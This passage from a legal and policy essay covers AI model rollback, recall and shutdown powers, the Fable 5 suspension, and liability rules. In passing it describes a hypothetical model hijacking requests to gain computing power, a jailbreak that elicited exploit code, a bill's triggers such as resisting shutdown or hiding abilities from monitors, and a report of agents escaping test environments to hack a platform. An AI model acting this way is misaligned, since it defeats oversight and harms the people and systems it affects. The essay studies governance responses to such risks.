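A legislature could give good test results more weight without making them conclusive. Ball suggests a rebuttable presumption as a softer version of his plan. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Ball concedes that some companies might then see too little benefit in joining.

The strength of a presumption depends on what the claimant must prove to overcome it, and Texas requires much more than Utah. An AI statute could let the claimant rebut the presumption by showing that the test did not cover the danger or that a safer design was available at reasonable cost. Such a rule would change little in most states, but in California it could remove the advantage claimants have under *Barker*, which shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

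Protection could also lapse, much as it can in Texas, for any danger that the developer knew about and did not report to its evaluator. This exception works only if claimants can see the company's internal records before the court decides whether the protection applies. In a suit against an IVO, the FRONTIER Act would not allow such access until the IVO had the chance to seek dismissal. If a future law protecting developers copied that procedure, a claimant could lose before learning that the developer had hidden a danger.

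Expiry dates would deal with outdated tests. A certificate might last six months, or until the developer made a substantial change to the model. The law that created the shield could expire too. The June draft would end its rules on IVOs after three years unless Congress renewed them. Applying the same rule to a developer's shield would force legislators to examine whether certified models had been safer.

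Another possibility is to limit only punitive damages when a developer has passed a relevant test. An injured person would still receive full compensation, and the developer would be protected from the least predictable part of an award. Courts already tend to limit punitive damages when a company has complied with recognised standards. But Weil's remedy for catastrophic risk depends on punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted to keep that remedy would have to apply the limit only to cases in which the accident could not have been far worse.

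The shield could also depend on the size of the loss. One variant of Ball's proposal would limit it to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage. The Institute's strict liability for property damage begins at $1 billion. One statute could therefore include both, with certificates protecting developers from smaller misuse claims and strict liability applying to catastrophes. Victims of a large disaster would then not have to prove fault, while someone hurt in a single shooting could recover nothing from the developer. Such a statute would need a compensation fund for victims of smaller incidents, which neither proposal includes.

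## How a deployed model version can be withdrawn or rolled back

Compensation from a court or a fund goes to people a model has already hurt, but the version that hurt them may still be answering other people's messages. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can remove the danger much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. Users have no copy of the weights, and the developer chooses which version receives their messages, so it can replace one version by sending the messages to another. Engineers call a return to an earlier version a rollback.

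In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how a developer could prepare to withdraw or roll back a model. They borrow from cybersecurity, where companies assume some attacks will succeed and plan their response in advance. They argue that some dangers appear only after release, when users connect a model to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

### From a warning to a switch

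If an update makes a chatbot more likely to support users' delusions, the developer first has to notice the problem. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists several ways the company could notice a problem, including automated monitoring, employee concerns, user complaints, and contact from regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the problem is real and how severe it is.

Rare failures make that judgement difficult. If the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, a monitoring program has 10 dangerous conversations to find. If it caught all 10 but also flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. O'Brien and colleagues warn that reviewers who see mostly false alarms start to ignore them. They suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some replies, and a high one for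 shutting the model down.

Someone must have the authority to shut a model down. In one imagined incident, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. Customers mark so many replies as unsatisfactory that an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. By five o'clock analysts know that something has tampered with the requests, but the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team has authority under the company's plan to shut the model down, and does so.

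Toyota gave similar authority to its factory workers, any of whom could pull a cord to stop the production line. Restarting can reasonably take longer than stopping. When volunteers fell ill in COVID-19 vaccine trials, companies paused the trials while independent safety boards investigated and regulators reviewed the boards' advice.

To roll back to an earlier version, the developer needs that version's weights, software that still runs them and enough computing power to serve everyone. A chatbot rereads the conversation before each reply, so the restored version might continue a delusion that the faulty one had encouraged. The developer may also need to end long conversations and clear some stored memories.

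Business customers need warning, and O'Brien and colleagues would first contact those for whom an interruption could be dangerous, such as makers of mental health apps. They want contracts to state that the developer may restrict a model and to require critical customers to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Without such terms, a guarantee of uninterrupted service could push the developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

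OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it could quickly roll back models worldwide. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could do so within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had named someone to take charge in an emergency. The 12-hour figure came from the institute's questionnaire and seems a reasonable benchmark. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the older GPT-4o in April 2025.

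### Choosing how much to withdraw

O'Brien and colleagues divide "deployment corrections" into five classes: restricting who can use the model, limiting how often people can use it, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. They treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to the newer model. The table adapts their scheme to the chatbot that supports delusions, with the mildest measures first.

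| Measure | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or filters | Tell the chatbot not to confirm claims of persecution | The model's underlying tendency remains |
| Disable a feature | Turn off long-term memory | Every user loses the feature |
| Restrict users or usage | Limit the length of conversations | The developer may not know who is at risk |
| Roll back | Restore the version from before the update | The older version may have other faults |
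| Withdraw fully | Remove the model and possibly its predecessors | Software that depends on the model stops working |

A developer can combine these measures, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. The mildest measure that removes the danger is usually best, but a developer can't identify it without knowing the cause. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers are getting past a model's filters, and the company considers keeping the model available only to approved customers. It decides against this because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

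Full withdrawal can range from taking the model off the market to destroying its weights. Destruction is hard to justify soon after an injury, because an expert may need the exact version to replay the victim's conversations. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes using the first six hours to preserve evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation.

### What developers now promise

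A developer may be able to withdraw a model without having promised to do so. METR (2025) found that developers' safety policies commonly included conditions for halting deployment if a dangerous capability emerged before the safeguards against it were ready. Since then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach their danger thresholds.

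Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends its change by arguing that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Where its specific commitments do not apply, it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision.

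The argument that a developer would fall behind its competitors is much weaker for a rollback than for a general pause, because the developer can keep selling the earlier version while it works on the next one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that response teams will "mitigate and contain incidents", but its section on incidents does not say when they would roll a model back or how quickly. The document also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's systemic risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. OpenAI could use those conditions as triggers for withdrawing the model.

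Both companies' commitments mainly concern catastrophic or systemic risks, so they would rarely require a developer to withdraw a chatbot that had harmed a few users individually.

### Where withdrawal fails

A developer can fully withdraw a model only if it controls every copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can take down its own download page, but copies on other people's computers keep working. Stolen or leaked copies of a private model would also keep working.

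Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, sees an advantage in giving businesses control over the models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it says that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. Each business can therefore withdraw a model from its own product, but Mistral cannot require it to.

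Fine-tuned derivatives are even harder to trace. Anyone can recognise an exact copy of a weights file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss the derivative, which may still have the original's fault. Cloud companies could help because, according to O'Brien and colleagues, most large-scale AI services run on their computers, but they are unlikely to find a small copy on a private machine.

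A developer may have to withdraw a faulty model version in several places, even if the model never leaves its servers. ChatGPT users mostly get the version OpenAI selects, but businesses that connect their own software through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can "pin" that software to one version. Software pinned to a faulty version will keep using it after OpenAI replaces it in ChatGPT, so OpenAI also has to stop serving that version through the API.

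Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and customers can be unsure which announcements apply to them. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked on Microsoft's support site whether a retirement notice covered that service, because Patel needed to switch models before a live product went down.

Software also comes to depend on how a particular model version behaves. A program that expects answers in a certain format may fail when another version words them differently, and an older model may be unable to read documents as long as the newer one could. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations that rely on older models can keep using some of them for a limited time. This is sensible for an ordinary upgrade, but in a safety recall it would leave people exposed to the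 fault.

### The risks of the older version

A rollback removes faults that the update introduced and brings back any that it had fixed. A newer model may be safer or more dangerous than an older one. For example, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on safety than its predecessor, although it was better at finishing complex tasks.

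Suppose that a developer estimates the serious injuries each version of its chatbot would contribute to in a month. These figures are invented.

| Cause of injury | Current version | Previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging delusions | 40 | 10 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 60 |

Rolling back would prevent 30 injuries from delusions but cause 35 from medical answers. A developer that looked only at delusions would therefore choose the more dangerous version and believe it had solved the problem. It would do better to keep the current version and restrict whatever is contributing to the delusions, or to roll back and block most medical questions until it has a proper fix.

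Rolling back a model may not fix the problem. After the April 2025 rollback, users were still talking to GPT-4o, whose overly affirming replies are the subject of eight lawsuits, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues' framework allows a developer to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether a rollback would help.

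The best way to check a rollback is to run the current and older versions on the same recent conversations and count the dangerous replies of every kind. The older version should be tested with the system prompt, filters and tools it would run with now, because these may have changed since it was last deployed. A developer can't do all this in the first hours of an emergency, but it could prepare by keeping one earlier version on standby and testing it whenever it adds a new safety evaluation. If the standby version had no comparable test results, a rollback could still be the right emergency measure, but the developer should treat it as provisional.

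### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also object to losing a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after an outcry from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to it.

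OpenAI (2026) later explained that these users had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026 it announced a second retirement, saying that newer models had better personalities and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, 21 months after its launch, but OpenAI told customers in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remain available through the API.

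OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety recall. The OECD's AI-written summary attributes the retirement to concerns about psychological harm, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither those concerns nor the lawsuits.

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more people depended on them. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had withdrawn Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, and OpenAI restored it almost immediately in response to complaints.

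The warmth those users missed is close to the affirming manner that the lawsuits blame. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may be at risk both from continuing to use it and from losing it overnight. The replacement has to respond well to that person's distress, and the CAREBench results on grief after a model update are not encouraging. Developers should test how a replacement responds to such grief before they switch, and tell users where to find human support. Two weeks' notice would be far too long, however, if the old version is encouraging people to kill themselves.

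### What a recall notice would contain

AI models do not appear to have a standard recall notice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from US rules on recall notices for consumer products. Another possible template is the EU's Code of Practice, which requires incident reports to cover the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. A model recall notice could combine the two in six items.

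| Item | What the notice should state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Its exact name, dates and channels, and the file's hash if the weights are public | Chatbot 3.2, in the app and API since 4 May |
| Hazard | What can happen and in what circumstances | It supports delusions of persecution in long conversations |
| Affected uses | Which products, users and derivatives are at risk | Companion apps, chats with memory, and fine-tuned copies |
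| Remedy | What the developer has done and what customers must do | The app now uses 3.1; API customers must switch and clear stored memories |
| Deadline | When each step must be complete | API access to 3.2 ends on 22 May |
| Proof of completion | How outsiders can tell that the version is no longer in use | An auditor confirms from server logs that 3.2 has answered no requests since that date |

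The remedy should include the replacement's test results for the hazard and for other serious risks, so customers can see whether they are exchanging one danger for another. A public notice explaining exactly how to make a model help with a weapon would spread the danger, so the developer could first send the technical details privately to affected companies, as software makers often do with security flaws.

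A developer that released downloadable weights could never prove that the recall was complete. It could still report which download sites had removed the file, which known derivatives were affected and how many businesses had confirmed switching. A deadline would bind only those who had agreed to one, for example in a licence.

A recall also needs follow-up. The EU's Code requires the developer to provide updates on a serious incident every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep records for at least five years. A recall notice could set the same timetable and commit the developer to keeping a sealed copy of the withdrawn version for as long as injured people can still sue.

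## Who can order a recall, and what a recall means for liability

OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update by choice. Anthropic had much less choice in June 2026, when US Commerce Department export controls took its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 19 days. *The AI Kill Switch*, by saanyaojha, calls this the first recall of a frontier model by government order. It is the closest case so far to such a recall, but the government never found either model defective.

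### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against helping hackers and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

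Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of this, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its older ones running.

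The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a minor flaw. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did very little to limit what an attacker could do.

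It took more away from ordinary users. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a proposal for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado cites British lawmakers who observed that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. Rozenshtein pointed out that export controls could also lock out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

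The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model. The filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It says that the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

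### Why the order was not a finding of defect

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

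It is doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as one, but only if someone "releases" the technology, and a chatbot user sees the model's answers rather than its weights. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests it could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case more broadly, saying that export law has always covered intangible technology and exists to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier models. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

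Whether or not the order was lawful, it is weak evidence on whether Fable was defective. Governments require export licences for many well-made products because they worry about who will receive them. The letter allowed American citizens to use Fable, which would make no sense if the government had thought it dangerous to its users. The government also didn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that Anthropic had failed to adopt a reasonable alternative design.

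The order would therefore do little to help someone injured by Fable win a product claim, or its removal to help Anthropic defend against one. Amazon's report might matter more, because if Anthropic had ignored it and a criminal had later used the same technique, the victim could have cited the report to show that the company knew of the weakness.

### Proposals for a shutdown authority

Maldonado wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a clear power to act. The government would give the developer written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, and a right of appeal. It would start with narrow remedies, such as restricting one capability or limiting access to vetted users, and order a full shutdown only if those failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. Before restricting an American model, officials would have to show that the same capability was not already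 available from open-weight or foreign models. This last condition makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can switch models, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because a vulnerable user is not looking for a harmful chatbot.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which includes:

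- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the model's abilities or actions from a monitoring system
- pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

The developer would then have to preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would check that it had. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

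As drafted, the bill probably would not have authorised the Fable order, because researchers had shown only that a trick worked and no covered incident had occurred. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to the chatbot deaths. A single suicide falls well short of ten deaths, and the bill does not specify whether deaths in separate conversations add up. Lawyers could also argue that a chatbot which encourages self-harm against its developer's instructions is pursuing an unintended goal.

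Critics doubt that a kill switch would help. According to CyberScoop, fixing the problem of agents that break through their guardrails "won't be that simple". The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the mandate would itself bring disaster. A shutdown mechanism does create a real security problem, since an attacker who gained control of it could cut off every hospital that used the model. But that is a stronger reason to protect the mechanism well and give critical users a fallback than to do without a mechanism, because developers already have to be able to stop models that they host.

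Developers disagree about how much power the government should have. Of the two plans the Institute for Security and Technology contrasts, only Anthropic's would connect a test result to a recall, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI's plan would make federal evaluations mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a release.

### How other products are recalled

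American regulators already recall cars, medical devices and household goods, even when the products met every applicable standard. Federal car safety law treats a safety defect and a breach of a standard as separate grounds for a recall. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration initially found that their fuel tanks were defective. None of those cars had been required to pass the rear-impact test introduced later.

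The systems differ mainly in who acts first and who checks the result. The table includes the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models for comparison.

| Product | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Check on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard | Usually the maker; the regulator can order a recall after investigating | Free repair, replacement or refund | The maker reports quarterly; the regulator can investigate the repair |
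| US medical devices | A risk to health; an order requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Usually the maker; the FDA can order it | Correction or removal | The maker checks that users got the notice and acted; the FDA decides when the recall ends |
| US consumer products | A substantial hazard | Usually the maker, by agreement with the regulator, which can order a recall after a hearing | Repair, replacement or refund | The maker sends progress reports |
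| General-purpose AI models in the EU | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Act prescribes no routine check |

None of the American systems clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, which usually excludes general chatbots. The consumer product statute covers "articles", so a court would have to stretch the word to include an online model.

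Tesla's recall of December 2023 is the closest precedent for a model update, because the company sent the remedy over the internet. The recall covered about two million cars, nearly all those Tesla had sold in the United States. The regulator had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed but agreed to add more prominent alerts and more checks on drivers. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the update.

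A completion rate would not have revealed that problem, because nearly every car could receive the update without visiting a garage. The same is true of a hosted chatbot, so a regulator overseeing an AI recall should ask for the rate of dangerous replies before and after the change, measured on the same kinds of conversation.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping one in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as taking back or disabling one that deployers already have. The provider of a hosted chatbot could do both by switching it off.

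The Commission can first evaluate the model, demand access to it and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. A provider that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The part of Article 93 that allows a recall does not expressly require a breach of the Act, so the Commission might be able to withdraw a model whose developer had run every required evaluation. No court has tested this reading. The Act explicitly covers compliant but dangerous systems in the high-risk category, which includes recruitment software. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority that finds that a compliant system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to remove the danger.

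The Commission's AI Office has already sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market. If that exemption covers the incidents, the Commission could have strong power to recall a released model but little power over the tests in which it first misbehaved.

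Even after a recall order, an injured user seeking compensation would have to prove a defect under the new product liability directive. A judge would consider the recall among other circumstances when deciding whether the product was defective.

### Duties after release

American tort law can also hold a company liable for what it fails to do after a sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn of a danger it later discovers, or should have discovered, if a reasonable seller would. The risk must be substantial and serious enough to justify the burden of warning. The seller must also be able to identify people who probably don't know about the danger and reach them with a warning they can act on. This duty can apply even if the product was not defective when sold.

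A developer that hosts a chatbot would struggle to argue that warning users was impractical, since it can show a message to everyone who opens the app. A developer that released a model's weights may not know who has them, but it could at least post a notice on the download page and contact known business users.

Section 11 sets a much narrower rule for recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acted unreasonably after a government directive specifically required the recall or after it volunteered to carry one out. The drafters thought that recalls could be very expensive and that regulators were better placed than juries to decide when they were worthwhile. A developer that announced a rollback but carelessly left the faulty version running for some business customers could be liable under the rule for voluntary recalls. California's standard jury instructions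 go further, letting jurors find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable one would have recalled or repaired the product, even without an order or promise to do so.

These rules assume that the seller no longer has the product, which fits downloaded weights much better than a hosted model. If a developer learns in March that its chatbot encourages delusions and a new user is hurt in May, the user's family can claim that the developer supplied a product in May that it knew was defective. This claim is simpler than arguing that the developer had a duty to recall the chatbot, and evaluations passed in January would be a weak defense against it.

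### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, an order that would reach beyond any single model version.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the allegation that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. It also cites executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny, the groups that sued call five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control, and argue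 that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. It does not provide damages, so it could not compensate a bereaved family. The groups would not have to prove that any model is a defective product, but they must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting its resources to deal with the practice.

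The companies may point to their compliance with SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the same court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct the legislature has expressly permitted. But it distinguished permitting an activity from merely not forbidding it. SB 53 requires frameworks and reports without declaring the resulting models lawful to sell, so compliance probably does not create a safe harbour here.

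The remedy is the greater difficulty. A judge can order a company to stop a particular practice and later check whether it obeyed. To bar a company from developing "advanced" models, the judge would have to define "advanced" and decide how much risk the public should accept, which courts usually leave to legislatures. A narrower order could be easier to defend. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the motion was still pending in November and that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

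### Whether a rollback proves the earlier version defective

After a rollback, an injured user will want to tell the jury that the developer thought the old version too dangerous to keep. Whether the jury may hear this depends on the court. If a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the developer denies this.

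California's equivalent rule mentions only negligence and "culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was badly hurt when his vehicle plunged into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer began making the gearbox from iron, which was stronger. The California Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply to strict liability and let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits to keep one improvement out of evidence.

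The difference could matter in the ChatGPT litigation. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, while the estate of his mother, whom he killed, is suing in state court over the same chatbot. If OpenAI made a safety change after the deaths, Rule 407 would generally stop his estate from using it to prove a defect, while *Ault* would help his mother's estate use it to support its strict liability claim. If the state court decided that ChatGPT was a service, his mother's estate would be left with only negligence, and *Ault* would no longer help.

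Federal Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the claimant's injury. Alice Carrier died in July 2025, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, so even in federal court the rule would not keep that rollback out of her mother's case. Several federal appeal courts have also declined to apply the rule where an outside authority imposed the change, because a company needs no encouragement to make a change it is required to make. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident even when they exclude the repair that followed.

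Jurors who do hear about a rollback still have to decide what it proves. A developer might withdraw a sound version because of a false alarm, and it would be unfortunate if jurors treated that caution as an admission that the model was defective. The rollback is much stronger evidence of a defect if the developer's own tests had shown that the withdrawn version gave more dangerous replies than its replacement.

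The court's reasoning in *Ault* depends on new victims suing. Suppose a faulty update has led to 40 claims worth $10 million each, and evidence of a rollback would raise each claimant's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Rolling back would add $40 million to the developer's expected damages. Suppose also that the update injures another 30 people a month. If all of them sue and half win, leaving it in place costs $150 million a month, and the developer should roll it back at once. But if only one in 20 of the new victims sues, the cost is $7.5 million a month. A developer that cared only about money might then keep the update running for up to five months if the first trials would be over by then. These figures are invented, but a low rate of claims is plausible because families often do not know what a chatbot said to someone who died.

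The risk of punitive damages, however, gives a developer a reason to fix a known fault, because jurors would be far angrier at a company that knowingly left it in place than at one that fixed it. A developer also has a third option that International Harvester lacked, which is to change the model without telling anyone. That protects future users but leaves past victims unaware that they may have a claim.

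For hosted models, the federal rule therefore seems better than California's. It disadvantages claimants relatively little, provided that courts make developers preserve the old version and hand over the tests that led to the rollback. An expert can then run both versions on the victim's conversations, and jurors can judge the difference without treating the rollback as an admission.
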